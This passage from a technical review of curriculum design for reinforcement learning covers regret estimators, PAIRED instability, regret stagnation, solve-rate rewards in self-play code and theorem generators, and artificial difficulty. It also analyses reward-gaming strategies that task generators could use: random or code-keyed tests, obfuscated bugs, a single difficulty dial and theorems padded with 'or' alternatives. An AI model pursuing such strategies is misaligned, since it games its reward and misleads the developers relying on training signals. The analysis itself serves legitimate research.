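The last row comes from their alternative, Sampling for Learnability. At regular intervals, it runs the solver on thousands of random levels and trains on those with the highest p(1 − p), in some domains mixed with fresh random levels. The extra attempts take little time in a fast simulator (2.2 seconds of a 37.9-second training cycle on mazes), but would take far longer on software tasks.

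Rutherford and colleagues compared the methods in JaxNav with one robot, JaxNav with four robots, ordinary mazes, and XLand-Minigrid, whose rules and goals vary between tasks. For their main test, they drew 10,000 random solvable levels and ran each solver ten times on every level. They then reran each solver on the levels where it had done worst, so that bad luck in the first round would not distort the result.

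In single-robot JaxNav, all methods did about equally well over the whole set of levels, but Sampling for Learnability did better on the worst ones. It also led on the worst levels in ordinary mazes and XLand-Minigrid, and outperformed the other methods with four robots. On hand-designed mazes, most methods were about equal.

Rutherford and colleagues ran a control experiment that helps separate regret from its estimates. On solvable pass/fail levels, regret is 1 − p, so they removed the impossible levels and selected by that score. In single-robot JaxNav, this was the only method that matched Sampling for Learnability on both the worst levels and a hand-designed test set. Using p(1 − p) inside PLR and ACCEL also improved on MaxMC. Both results suggest that the problem was in the estimates, at least in this domain. All these tasks are deterministic, however, so the experiments do not show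 how well any of the scores would work on Task B.

### Newer estimators

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) explains why the older scores miss hard levels. PVL counts only attempts that go better than expected, but attempts at hard levels tend to go worse. MaxMC needs at least one very successful attempt, which is unlikely on the hardest levels.

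The paper's replacement, Maximized Negative Advantage (MNA), detects places where the solver was doing well and then went wrong. At any point in an attempt, the reward so far plus the estimated value of the current state is the return the solver could have expected from the start if it repeated its moves up to that point. If the task is deterministic and the value estimates are accurate, the highest of these totals is a lower bound on the best achievable return. Subtracting the value at the start then gives a lower bound on regret. The version used in practice averages similar comparisons over the whole attempt.

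If the value function is too optimistic, an impossible level can still score well. MNA therefore gives 0 to any level the solver has never solved, including those that are hard but possible. This rule doesn't apply to Task B, which the solver often passes. When the solver fails, the return is 0.5 below the prediction, so B's score would average about 0.25.

The table shows the share of test levels that solvers completed, averaged over eight runs. Some of the mazes require a key to open a door. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares.

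| Training levels chosen by | Mazes | Mazes with keys | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 76% | 52% | 0% |
| PLR with PVL | 75% | 3% | 13% |
| PLR with MaxMC | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| PLR with MNA | 92% | 84% | 36% |
| ACCEL with PVL | 87% | 45% | 16% |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 86% | 72% | 51% |
| ACCEL with MNA | 91% | 90% | 21% |
| Sampling for Learnability | 88% | 68% | 2% |

In mazes with keys, choosing levels by PVL under PLR was far worse than choosing them at random. MNA was the best score in both kinds of maze, but in Sokoban it did much worse than MaxMC under ACCEL. The paper suggests this is because most random Sokoban levels are impossible and many of the rest are hard, so a score that favors hard levels is less useful there. Sampling for Learnability did well in ordinary mazes but almost completely failed in Sokoban, so it isn't a general solution either.

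*TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) argues that PVL misses the part of regret that comes from misunderstanding how the environment behaves, so it keeps PVL and adds a term for how badly another network predicts the solver's next observation. Adding this term to ACCEL raised the average solve rate on 12 test mazes from 49% to 65% after 10,000 training updates.

The extra term, which measures prediction error, can stay high on random events because the network can't learn to predict them, however long it trains. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the term becomes noisy when the environment changes very randomly. Giving it too much weight can also hurt performance in ordinary mazes. Their complete system, which also estimates how practice on one level affects others, solved 70% of test mazes with the usual weight on prediction error and 7% with 100 times that weight.

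Some methods estimate the best achievable return directly. According to *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an earlier method called FARR trains a policy on each task to find out how well it can be done. When computing power is limited, better estimates mean fewer tasks. The paper itself trains a classifier to predict whether a task is feasible, and describes this as an approximation of the best achievable return. None of these newer methods has solved the problem, because the best score changes with the domain and direct estimates take a lot of computation.

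### When the generator is hard to train

A score that works for selecting levels may also fail as a reward for a generator. In *Improving Regret Approximation*, solvers trained on levels from generators rewarded with PVL or MaxMC did no better than solvers trained on random mazes, and usually did worse.

Even with a better score, the generator has to learn to design tasks. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) examines why PAIRED often performs worse than its theory suggests. The generator must make many choices to build a maze, but it receives a reward only after the agents have attempted it. Both agents also keep changing, so the same maze can earn a different reward later. The generator often settled on a narrow set of designs before training was over. In one maze setting, its mazes became emptier as training continued.

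In a car-racing simulator, the generator defined each track by placing 12 points. Early on, it found tracks that the solver drove badly, and the solver never recovered. After about two million steps, the tracks became much simpler, yet the generator kept earning reward because the antagonist could drive them and the solver could not. After five million steps, the solver still couldn't drive simple round tracks, even though the antagonist had trained with the same algorithm on the same tracks. Jiang likewise describes PAIRED producing simple tracks that happened to favor the antagonist.

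This is a degenerate curriculum, but the regret is real, since the antagonist's driving shows that the solver could do much better. The solver isn't learning from these tracks, and its continued failure keeps regret high, so the objective doesn't push the generator to change them.

Mediratta and colleagues tried two main fixes. An entropy bonus rewards the generator and both agents for keeping their choices varied. Imitation trains the solver to copy the antagonist's actions, and in some versions the antagonist also copies the solver. They tested the fixes on 12 mazes, using solvers trained on mazes with 25 blocks:

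| Method | Average solve rate |
|---|---|
| Original PAIRED | 24% |
| Entropy bonus | 45% |
| Solver imitates antagonist | 18% |
| Entropy bonus, solver imitates antagonist | 59% |
| Robust PLR, with no trained generator | 64% |

Imitation alone made PAIRED worse, but it helped when combined with the entropy bonus. In car racing, the bonus with two-way imitation beat Robust PLR, which trains only on replayed levels. In mazes with up to 60 blocks, the bonus alone worked best. These fixes can make a trained generator competitive, but the right combination depends on the domain.

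*Improving Regret Approximation* instead changes how the generator builds the maze. Its generator fills in each part as it comes into the solver's view, so the reward for each choice arrives sooner and the generator doesn't build parts the solver never sees. Solvers completed 96% of ordinary test mazes under this method and 34% when the generator built the whole maze in advance, though both used MNA as the reward. The same score can therefore give very different results depending on how the generator builds the maze. The new method takes about four times as long to train as PLR or ACCEL.

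### Regret that no training can remove

An exact measure of regret would prevent the estimation errors but could still produce a useless curriculum. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a pair of T-shaped mazes. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and the solver can't tell which maze it is in. The solver receives 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for choosing the wrong side.

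In each maze, a policy that always turns the correct way earns 1, but the solver needs one policy for both mazes. If it guesses evenly, it averages 0 and has a regret of 1 in each. Favoring one side would lower its regret in one maze and raise it in the other, so it has an irreducible worst-case regret of 1. A coding task has the same problem if its hidden tests require a function name that the description never gives.

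Now suppose the generator can also build ordinary mazes, where the reward is at most 0.9 for success and 0 for failure. Their regret can't exceed 0.9, so the generator always scores higher with the T-mazes. The solver has nothing left to learn from the T-mazes, but it rarely or never practices on the ordinary ones. Even a solver that fails every ordinary maze can satisfy the minimax-regret criterion, because its largest regret is still 1. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

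The experiments used exact regret, so estimation error can't explain the results. In the maze experiment, a version of PLR trained almost entirely on T-mazes, and its solvers did poorly on ordinary mazes. In another version, the generator could blank out the solver's observations. Training then consisted almost entirely of levels with blank observations, although these solvers still completed many of the test mazes.

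The effect is starker in a game with 64 levers. The correct lever gives a reward of 1, and the others give −1. The generator chooses whether to show the solver the answer, and hiding it multiplies the rewards by 10. Even the best strategy has a regret of about 19.7 when the answer is hidden, whereas ignoring a visible answer produces a regret of at most 2. PLR therefore trained its solver almost exclusively on games with the answer hidden. The solver achieved the best possible success rate on those games, about 1 in 64, but it also failed when the answer was visible.

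Beukman and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called ReMiDi, which works in rounds:

1. Train the solver and generator on the usual regret game until they settle.
2. Set aside the levels that the generator chose, and hold the solver's behavior fixed in every situation that could arise on them.
3. Play the regret game again on the remaining levels, changing the solver's behavior only in situations that it can distinguish from the earlier ones.
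4. Repeat until no levels remain or, in practice, for a small number of rounds, such as four.

"Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design" proves that, if every round reaches equilibrium, the solver keeps its original worst-case guarantee and the largest regret on the remaining levels never increases. In the lever game, ReMiDi matched PLR when the answer was hidden and was perfect when it was visible. It also outperformed PLR in the maze and blindfold experiments. In a robot experiment, the generator could set either walking tasks or tasks in which the solver guessed a hidden action for a large reward or penalty. Solvers trained with PLR averaged walking scores of −50 with one simulated robot, Ant, and 126 with another, Walker, while those trained with ReMiDi averaged 257 and 344.

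ReMiDi needs to know whether a situation could have arisen on an earlier level. Beukman and colleagues could compute this exactly in their small test environments, but acknowledge that doing so may be impractical elsewhere. They also designed their experiments to contain irreducible regret, and note that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy can often do well on every level. Another is that irreducible regret matters less when regret estimates are poor, so better estimators may make stagnation more common.

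## Rewarding an intermediate solve rate

Regret depends on the best achievable return, which designers usually have to estimate. Many designers of generators for language models avoid this problem by using only the solve rate, and reward tasks that the solver solves only some of the time. Impossible tasks then score badly without a second agent or a value function. But a task whose test passes at random can score as well as any useful task, and training the solver does not lower its score.

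### Why p(1 − p)

The best-known measure of this kind is p(1 − p), which Rutherford and colleagues used to select levels. It is the variance of a pass-or-fail outcome. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the mean is p. A pass is 1 − p away from the mean and happens with probability p, while a failure is p away and happens with probability 1 − p. The average squared distance is therefore

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

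This is 0 for a task the solver always passes or never passes, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is one half.

When the variance is zero, all attempts get the same mark and GRPO has nothing to learn from. *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (2025) measures how much the solver learns by the average size of the advantage (an attempt's mark relative to the group's average). Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, this average is 2√(p(1 − p)) for a solve rate p between 0 and 1. Like the variance, p(1 − p), it peaks at p = 0.5, but its curve is flatter. At p = 0.1, the variance is 36% of its maximum and the average advantage is 60% of its maximum.

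*LearnAlign* (2025) interprets the formula p(1 − p) as the product of two things the solver needs, successes to learn from (which occur with frequency p) and room for improvement (1 − p). The same formula follows from a simplified model in which a single number, the log-odds of success, determines the solver's chance of passing a task. As that number increases, p rises at a rate of p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half.

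The case against tasks with zero variance is much stronger than the case for any particular reward curve for solve rates between 0 and 1. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) notes that very little work has examined training on tasks with p(1 − p) above zero. A proof shows that maximizing p(1 − p) maximizes expected improvement, but only for one basic algorithm in a very simplified setting.

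The rule about zero variance doesn't always hold, because it assumes the solver is rewarded only for passing. Liu and colleagues also give the solver credit for completed subtasks. Eight failed attempts can then earn different rewards if some got further than others, so a task the solver never completes can still provide a signal.

### Reward shapes in use

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of the most widely copied rewards. One language model both writes and solves tasks about short Python programs. Each task consists of a program, an input and the output the program produces from it. The solver has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write the program from examples. Running the code supplies the correct answer, so nobody has to label the tasks. The system began with a single program that returned its input unchanged, and the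 model wrote all the other tasks.

The solver attempts each new task eight times, and the generator's reward depends on the solve rate s:

- 0 if s = 0 or s = 1
- 1 − s otherwise

This reward favors the hardest tasks that the solver still sometimes passes, whereas p(1 − p) is the same at solve rates of 20% and 80%.

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, adapted the reward for software. Their generator plants bugs in real code repositories, and its reward is:

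- −1 if the bug fails the validity checks
- −α if the bug is valid but s = 0 or s = 1
- 1 − (1 + α)s otherwise

With α set to 0.8, this reward on valid tasks is 1.8 times the Absolute Zero reward, minus 0.8, so both rewards rank valid tasks in the same order. The constant α mainly determines how much higher a valid but useless bug scores (−0.8) than an invalid one (−1).

Other systems give the highest reward for an intermediate solve rate. The difficulty term in Liu and colleagues' reward is 1 − |2s − 1|, which peaks when the solve rate s is one half. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) gives a reward of 1 for any solve rate within a chosen band, −α for a solve rate of 0 or 1, 0 for any other solve rate, and −1 for invalid bugs. Some systems that lack a checker calculate s from how often the solver's answers agree, which is a less direct measure of success.

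The table shows the five specimen tasks' scores under four of these formulas. The last three columns give the average reward when the solver makes eight attempts, assuming each task passes the validity checks.

| Task | p | p(1 − p) | Absolute Zero | Self-play SWE-RL | 1 − \|2s − 1\| |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: walled-in maze | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.80 | 0 |
| B: random test | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
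| C: longer multiplication | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| D: renamed copy | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| E: useful repair | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

Each formula depends only on the solve rate, so none can distinguish B from D or C from E. *CompassPlay* makes the same criticism of these rewards. Two of the formulas rank the random test above the useful repair. The Absolute Zero and Self-play SWE-RL rewards rank the random test lower, but only because it passes half the time, and a generator that can write random tests can also choose how often they pass.

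### The best solve rate to aim for

Wei and colleagues work out which true solve probability p maximizes a generator's expected reward. They use the expected reward because the generator can influence only p, while the actual reward depends on s, the solve rate measured over eight attempts.

For valid tasks, this average has a short formula. The expression 1 − 1.8s gives the correct reward at every solve rate except 0, including −0.8 at s = 1. At s = 0 it would give 1 instead of −0.8, which is 1.8 too high. All eight attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^8, and the average of s is p, so

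expected reward = 1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)^8

The slope of this curve is −1.8 + 14.4(1 − p)^7, which is zero when (1 − p)^7 = 1/8. The expected reward therefore peaks at about 0.37, when p = 1 − 8^(−1/7), or about 0.257. Wei and colleagues read the best p off a graph as "around 0.2."

The last term in the formula discourages the generator from proposing extremely hard tasks. A single task earns the highest reward, 0.775, when the solver passes one of eight attempts. But a generator that aimed for a true solve probability of one in eight would earn an average reward of only 0.16, because the solver would fail all eight attempts about a third of the time.

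The solve probability that maximizes the average reward depends on the number of attempts but not on α. It is 0.5 with two attempts, 0.37 with four and 0.17 with 16. Using more attempts to measure the solve rate more precisely therefore also pushes the generator toward harder tasks. With two attempts, the average Absolute Zero reward is exactly p(1 − p).

Under the Self-play SWE-RL reward with eight attempts, a valid task has a positive expected reward only when p is between about 0.09 and 0.55. Task E starts at p = 0.25 with an expected reward of 0.37. The expected reward falls to 0.09 when the solver can pass the task half the time and to −0.62 when it can pass 90% of the time, so the generator has to find a new task. But if Task B's random test passes with probability 0.257, the task's expected reward stays at 0.37 whatever the solver does, and the generator never has to replace it.

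### Variance from ignorance and variance from chance

Tasks B and E both produce a mix of passes and failures, but for different reasons. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and can be reduced, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance and cannot. Its standard example of aleatoric uncertainty is a coin flip. The solver fails Task E because it hasn't reliably learned to trace errors, which training can fix, but nothing it could learn would affect the result on Task B.

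The two kinds of variance can be written separately. Let q be the probability that the checker passes a particular answer. Across all the answers the solver might give, q averages p, and

p(1 − p) = variance of q between answers + average of q(1 − q)

Task E's checker always returns the same verdict on the same answer, so q is either 0 or 1, the second term is zero, and all the variance comes from differences between answers. On Task B, q is one half for every answer, so the first term is zero and all the variance comes from the checker.

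The solver can learn what to do more often only from differences between answers. On Task B, training raises the probability of whichever answers happened to pass. These changes cancel out on average, but each one still adds noise to the solver's weights. The simplified model that supports p(1 − p) does not apply to Task B, because it assumes that the solver's behavior determines its chance of passing.

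One safeguard is to run the checker on the same answer more than once and reject any task whose result changes. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues run each proposed program twice and require the same output. They also ban Python modules that could introduce randomness or depend on the clock, as well as a hashing module.

Running a test only twice would be a weak check of whether it is deterministic. A test that passes with probability 0.257 gives the same result twice in a row 62% of the time. Even with ten runs, about 5% of such tests would look deterministic.

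### Random tests that look deterministic

Wei and colleagues argue that even a perfect check for determinism would not be enough. A test can compute its verdict from the text of the submitted code using a fixed but effectively arbitrary rule. The same code always gets the same verdict, so repeating runs won't expose the problem. But different solutions get unrelated verdicts, and they pass at about the rate the generator chose.

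In the formula above, this moves all the variance into the differences between answers, where it looks like useful variance. A solver that repeated a passing answer word for word would pass every time but would have learned nothing that helps with another task.

More rules don't solve the problem in principle. If the designers require the original, correct code to pass, the generator can write a test that makes an exception for that code. If the generator can't change the tests, it can put the random failure in the program under repair and make the whole codebase so hard to read that the solver can't find it. In Self-play SWE-RL, the system restores the original test files before it grades a repair, so the generator can't leave a random test in one of them. But the generator also writes the script that runs the tests and the parser that reads the results.

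Wei and colleagues call a strategy dominant if it earns the generator its best reward whatever the solver does. They acknowledge that the version with unreadable code isn't strictly dominant, because the solver could lower the generator's reward, although it has no reason to. They also think that even a superintelligent generator might never find these strategies unless it was aware of its training setup.

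In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) came closest to a random test in actual training. They trained a model to write Python programs and predict their output, as in Absolute Zero. In two of their runs, they graded the answers against the real output and changed only the validity gate. One gate admitted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice, while the other admitted any response the system could parse.

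| Accuracy at predicting output | Python | Small artificial language |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | about 14% | about 53% |
| Trained with the gate | 71% | 61% |
| Trained without the gate | 0.2% | 50% |

Without the gate, many Python tasks came to have outputs that depended on side effects, on how the computer displayed decimals, or on a setting that Python randomizes each time it starts. In the artificial language, where outputs can't be ambiguous, the solver failed to improve but didn't collapse. This suggests that ambiguity caused much of the collapse in Python.

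Pu and colleagues' reward was 1 − s, even at s = 0, so a program whose output nobody could predict earned the maximum. The open gate also let in programs that failed to run. These runs therefore don't show a generator tuning random tasks to an ideal solve rate, but they do show that tasks with arbitrary answers can fill a curriculum if nothing excludes them.

### One difficulty dial

In the second strategy, which Wei and colleagues call tunnel vision, the generator finds one setting that controls difficulty and keeps adjusting it as the solver improves. Their example is long multiplication, where the setting is the number of digits, as in Task C. This strategy works even when the generator has few options and every task is fair.

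Suppose the solver gets each step of a multiplication right with probability a, and passes only if all n steps are right, so that p = a^n. When a is 0.9, a problem with about 13 steps has the ideal solve rate of 0.257. If practice raises a to 0.99, problems need about 135 steps to keep that solve rate, and at 0.999 they need about 1,360. The solver's error rate per step has fallen by a factor of 100, and the generator has earned an average reward of 0.37 throughout, but the solver has practiced only multiplication.

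In software, the generator could hide the same type of bug under more and more layers of confusing code. It could also join several tasks together and require the solver to pass them all. Two unrelated tasks that the solver passes half the time each make one task with a solve rate of 25%, which is almost ideal. As the solver improves, the generator only has to join more tasks.

A narrow task can teach the solver something, unlike a random test. But Wei and colleagues object that the solver can't keep improving at any one thing forever, so learning eventually stops while the generator continues to earn its best reward. Checks for broken tasks miss this problem because the narrow tasks aren't broken. Detecting it requires comparing tasks with each other or testing whether practice on them improves anything else.

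There is some evidence of narrowing in practice, such as the drift toward sorting puzzles in Wolf and colleagues' generator. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) warns of a similar problem in methods that choose from existing prompts. If they select prompts only by the strength of the learning signal, they can keep returning to a few kinds even though others would also be useful.

### Stopping before the best strategy

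In chess or Go, more self-play is generally better, because a player that fully exploits the rules is a strong player. But Wei and colleagues argue that a task generator that fully exploits its reward gives the solver nothing useful to learn, so they want self-play to stop before that point.

One suggestion is to base the generator's work on a large and varied collection of real material, such as code repositories, and to keep it close to the approach in its original instructions. The generator can still learn to pass the validity checks and to judge difficulty somewhat better. For language skills, the recommendation is to continue training on current human language, because two models that practice only with each other may drift into a private way of communicating.

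These measures limit how far the generator can move toward a bad strategy, but they don't make the strategy less rewarding. They also leave designers to decide when to stop, and Wei and colleagues give no rule for that.

### Training on planted bugs

Self-play SWE-RL used a version of Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model, from before that model's own reinforcement learning stage. The same model both generates and solves the tasks. As the generator, it receives a repository with its software installed, but no description of the tests or how to run them. It has to find the tests and learn how to run them, plant a bug that makes some of them fail, and then remove or weaken tests to hide the bug.

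The system checks that the tests pass on the original code, that enough of them fail on the buggy code, and that every changed file contributes to the bug. The solver sees the buggy code and the test changes that would expose the bug, but no natural-language description of it. If a repair attempt fails, the system can turn the resulting code into a new bug for the solver to fix.

Wei and colleagues trained the model for 150 steps and tested it on two sets of real software problems. The share of problems it solved rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, the model also outperformed one that practiced on human-written bug reports and tests in the same repositories. Comparisons on SWE-bench Verified usually have a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so noise is unlikely to explain the overall gain, though it could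 explain smaller differences between versions.

When Wei and colleagues simply asked the generator for bugs, it tended to make superficial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. They got better results by telling it to remove substantial pieces of code, which the solver then had to rebuild. They got the best results by mixing this with a second instruction, to undo selected changes from the project's history. Even the one-line bugs improved the solver, though less than the other two approaches did.

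Another experiment trained the generator and solver separately. Training only the generator made the model worse at fixing bugs. Training only the solver, on valid and solvable bugs saved from earlier runs, helped less than full self-play. Wei and colleagues conclude that the solver benefits from a stream of new bugs that changes as the model does.

### How much the solve rate contributed

A further experiment suggests that this benefit does not come from rewarding the right solve rate. Wei and colleagues replaced the generator's reward with one that gave 1 for any valid bug and −1 for any invalid one, regardless of the solver's results. The final model was almost as good, and they describe the advantage of including the solve rate as "largely negligible."

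Wei and colleagues suspect that a single noisy number tells the generator too little about how to write a better bug. A calculation supports this, because at the ideal solve probability of 0.257, the reward for one bug has a standard deviation of about 0.44, but its average is only 0.28 higher than for a bug that the solver fixes half the time. Chance therefore often hides the difference. Wei and colleagues also argue that bugs that are too easy or too hard waste computation but don't harm the solver.

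The generator still changed during this experiment because it shares weights with the solver. The comparison therefore tests the solve-rate reward, not whether a generator should develop alongside its solver.

Absolute Zero's own tests support this. Its best 7-billion-parameter model improved from 40.2% to 50.4% on average across coding and mathematics benchmarks, without any human-written training tasks. In a separate comparison using a related base model, full training reached 46.8% and training only the solver's role reached 45.4%. Rewarding the generator therefore added 1.4 points, while showing it some of its earlier tasks and asking for something different added 3.0.

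*CompassPlay* later repeated the comparison between Absolute Zero's reward and training only the solver's role. Training with the reward gave a higher score on coding (56.9% vs. 55.0%) and a slightly lower one on mathematics (47.7% vs. 48.0%). The scores with the reward average three runs, while the solver-only scores come from a single run, so the mathematics result is best read as a tie.

Other kinds of feedback may give the generator more information than a solve rate does. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), which trains models on mathematical optimization problems, a reward based on each problem's structure worked better than one based on its solve rate. *SWE-growth* (2026) adds a teacher model to self-play on planted bugs. In one project, the teacher fixed a trained generator's bug in all four attempts but an untrained generator's bug in only one of four.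 The solver fixed each bug in two of four attempts. The full method beat self-play without a teacher by 2.8 percentage points on SWE-Bench Pro, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from training the generator.

In Self-play SWE-RL, Wei and colleagues present the random test and tunnel vision as theoretical strategies and report no case of either. But their generator barely benefited from the solve-rate reward, so it probably had not optimized that reward very far. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a stronger generator or a much longer run would lead to gaming.

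The one-line bugs are not clear evidence of gaming either. They more likely came from the vague instruction, since better instructions largely fixed the problem. A bug so simple that the solver always fixes it earns the generator −0.8, close to the lowest possible reward. A small change may be a safe way to avoid the −1 for an invalid bug, but it doesn't exploit the part of the reward that favors intermediate solve rates.

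Zhao and colleagues observed a small shortcut. To make tasks harder over time, they required some new programs to build on earlier ones, and a filter rejected any that didn't use them. The model often wrote a program that called an earlier one and returned its result unchanged, which met the requirement without adding any difficulty. This shortcut exploited a rule about how to build the program rather than the solve-rate reward.

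They also found programs with variables that gave away the answer. Removing the variables made results worse, even though these programs had looked like wasted practice. One of their explanations is that the solver still had to reason its way to the answer. Another is that the generator couldn't adapt to a change made after it had written the task.

Neither system is a clear example of a generator exploiting a reward for intermediate solve rates. A clearer case comes from theorem proving, where a generator rewarded partly for difficulty gradually produced more needlessly convoluted theorems.

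## Problems made hard without becoming useful

A task has artificial difficulty when it is hard only because it is long, cluttered or requires many routine steps. Such a task teaches the solver little, even if it is valid, solvable and has exactly the solve rate that the generator's reward favors. Task C, the lengthened multiplication, is a simple example, and Wei and colleagues' tunnel-vision argument gives a theoretical reason to expect more tasks like it.

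Length and clutter are not always bad, since a solver that makes mistakes in long proofs may need practice on them. Difficulty is artificial if practice on the task doesn't help with the tasks people care about, and the solve rate doesn't measure whether it helps.

Artificial difficulty is easiest to see in theorem proving, because a proof checker removes most doubts about validity. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs, and its compiler accepts a proof only if every step follows. The generator has to write only the theorem's statement, because Lean can check any proof the solver submits. Once Lean has accepted a proof, we know that the task wasn't impossible, like the walled-in maze, and that the solver didn't pass by luck, as in the random test. A provable theorem can still be pointless, for example when its assumptions contradict each other and therefore imply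 any conclusion.

### How to pad a theorem

A generator can make a provable theorem longer by attaching any number of alternatives to it with "or". If A can be proved, then "A or B" can be proved whatever B is, so the generator does not risk losing its reward by writing something unprovable. The solver needs to prove only one alternative, but it has to find one it can prove.

Suppose only one of k alternatives is provable, and the solver picks one at random. If it proves the provable alternative 90% of the times it picks it, its solve rate is 0.9/k, which is 45% with two alternatives and about 13% with seven. A real solver would choose better than at random, but extra alternatives could still lower its solve rate without requiring any new mathematical idea.

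### Early signs in Minimo and STP

In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) trained Minimo, an early system of this kind, from only the axioms of logic, arithmetic or group theory. A single model wrote theorems and guided the search for their proofs, and its training favored writing theorems that were provable but hard for the current solver. According to Chen and Li (2026) in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Minimo's generator tended to make its theorems longer and more complicated instead of deeper.

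Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, took precautions against this. Their Self-play Theorem Prover starts with a language model that already knows how to write proofs. In each round:

1. The generator receives a theorem that the solver has proved, the proof, and usually a lemma (a smaller result) that the proof uses. It writes a related theorem.
2. The solver makes 32 attempts at each new theorem, and 32 at each theorem in an existing dataset that it has not yet proved.
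3. The system keeps new theorems with a solve rate above 0 and at most one quarter, provided the solver's proof uses the given lemma.
4. An "elegancy filter" divides the length of each theorem's shortest correct proof by the length of its statement, and discards the 20% with the lowest ratios.
5. The generator trains on the theorems that remain.

The filter targets theorems whose proofs are short relative to their statements. A 300-character proof gives a ratio of 3 for a 100-character statement, but 0.3 for a 1,000-character one. Padding that lengthens the proof as much as the statement would get past the filter. The filter also discards the same share of theorems however many are contrived. If half were contrived and the filter discarded 20% of the total, all of them contrived, 37.5% of the remainder would still be contrived. Dong and Ma's ablations, which remove one component at a time,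 test other parts of the system, so they don't show how much the filter helped.

In early experiments, the generator also drifted toward algebra, even when it started from theorems in number theory. Dong and Ma attribute this partly to the many inequalities in their dataset. In response, they gave more weight to generated theorems that resembled the dataset's unproved ones and limited how often any one lemma could appear in the generator's inputs.

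Some odd theorems remained. One starting theorem was that n − 1 divides n^k − 1, leaving no remainder. The generator turned this into a theorem that the remainder is at most 1. Dong and Ma call it "somewhat unusual" and note that the bound is not tight, but they suggest that it may still help the model connect algebra with number theory.

The generated theorems were useful overall. After 48 rounds, with 3.6 million generated theorems and 241 million proof attempts, the system had proved 28.5% of the dataset, compared with a previous best of 13.2%. Dong and Ma also retrained the final model with and without proofs of the generated theorems. Including these proofs raised the share of problems solved from 58.3% to 61.2% on one benchmark and from 17.4% to 19.5% on another.

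One reason was that the solver got so little practice from the dataset's own unproved theorems. At one point in a related experiment, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at them succeeded, whereas the solver proved at least 47% of the generated theorems. Dong and Ma checked 20 of the unproved theorems by hand and found that 13 could not be proved, for example because the original ordinary-language problem had left out an assumption.

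### Self-Guided Self-Play

Dong and Ma later worked with Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) on *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, which studies longer runs of this kind of training. They argue that generators rewarded only for difficulty eventually produce needlessly complex problems, and that the solver then stops improving. Their remedy, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), adds a third role, a guide that judges the generated theorems.

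The goal was to prove as many theorems as possible from a fixed set of hard targets. Bailey and colleagues started with a large collection of math problems that software had translated into Lean. They removed theorems that earlier models often proved and theorems whose negations a model could prove, then sampled 5,000 of the rest. Finally, they removed those that GPT-5 mini identified as unprovable, leaving 3,323 targets.

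All three roles began as copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. For each target that the solver had not yet proved, the generator wrote one related theorem that was supposed to be simpler and useful for proving the target. The solver made eight attempts at every target and every generated theorem. It then trained on its correct proofs, but only for theorems with a solve rate of one half or less. The generator's reward was a product:

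reward = solve-rate score × guide score

The solve-rate score is 0 if the solver never proves the theorem, or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. Otherwise it is 1 − s, much like the Absolute Zero reward. The guide score comes from three ratings:

- Relevance to the target runs from 0 to 5.
- Complexity of the conclusion runs from 0 to 4. A single clear statement gets 0, and a choice between many unrelated alternatives gets 4.
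- Redundancy is 1 if the theorem contains assumptions that its proof doesn't need, and 0 otherwise.

The guide score is 0 if complexity is 3 or 4. Otherwise, it is relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy), with negative sums set to 0. The highest possible score is 8.

Suppose the solver proves a messy statement made of unrelated alternatives in one of eight attempts, and a clean, useful lemma in three of eight. Their solve-rate scores are 0.875 and 0.625, so the messy statement would earn the higher reward if only difficulty counted. The guide gives the messy statement 0. It gives the lemma 7 if it rates the lemma 4 for relevance and finds no unnecessary complexity or redundancy. Multiplying each problem's two scores gives final rewards of 0 for the messy statement and about 4.4 for the lemma.

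The guide is stricter about complexity than about relevance, because the relevance rating is only one term in a sum. A clean theorem unrelated to the target can get a relevance rating of 1 and still have a guide score of 4. That theorem earns a reward of 3.5 if the solver proves it once in eight attempts. A directly useful lemma with a guide score of 7 earns the same reward if the solver proves it half the time.

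Bailey and colleagues wrote these criteria after a long test run in which they read generated theorems and identified their flaws. The guide therefore began the main experiment with instructions to mark down flaws that people had already found. It received some extra training to answer in the right format, but it did not learn during self-play.

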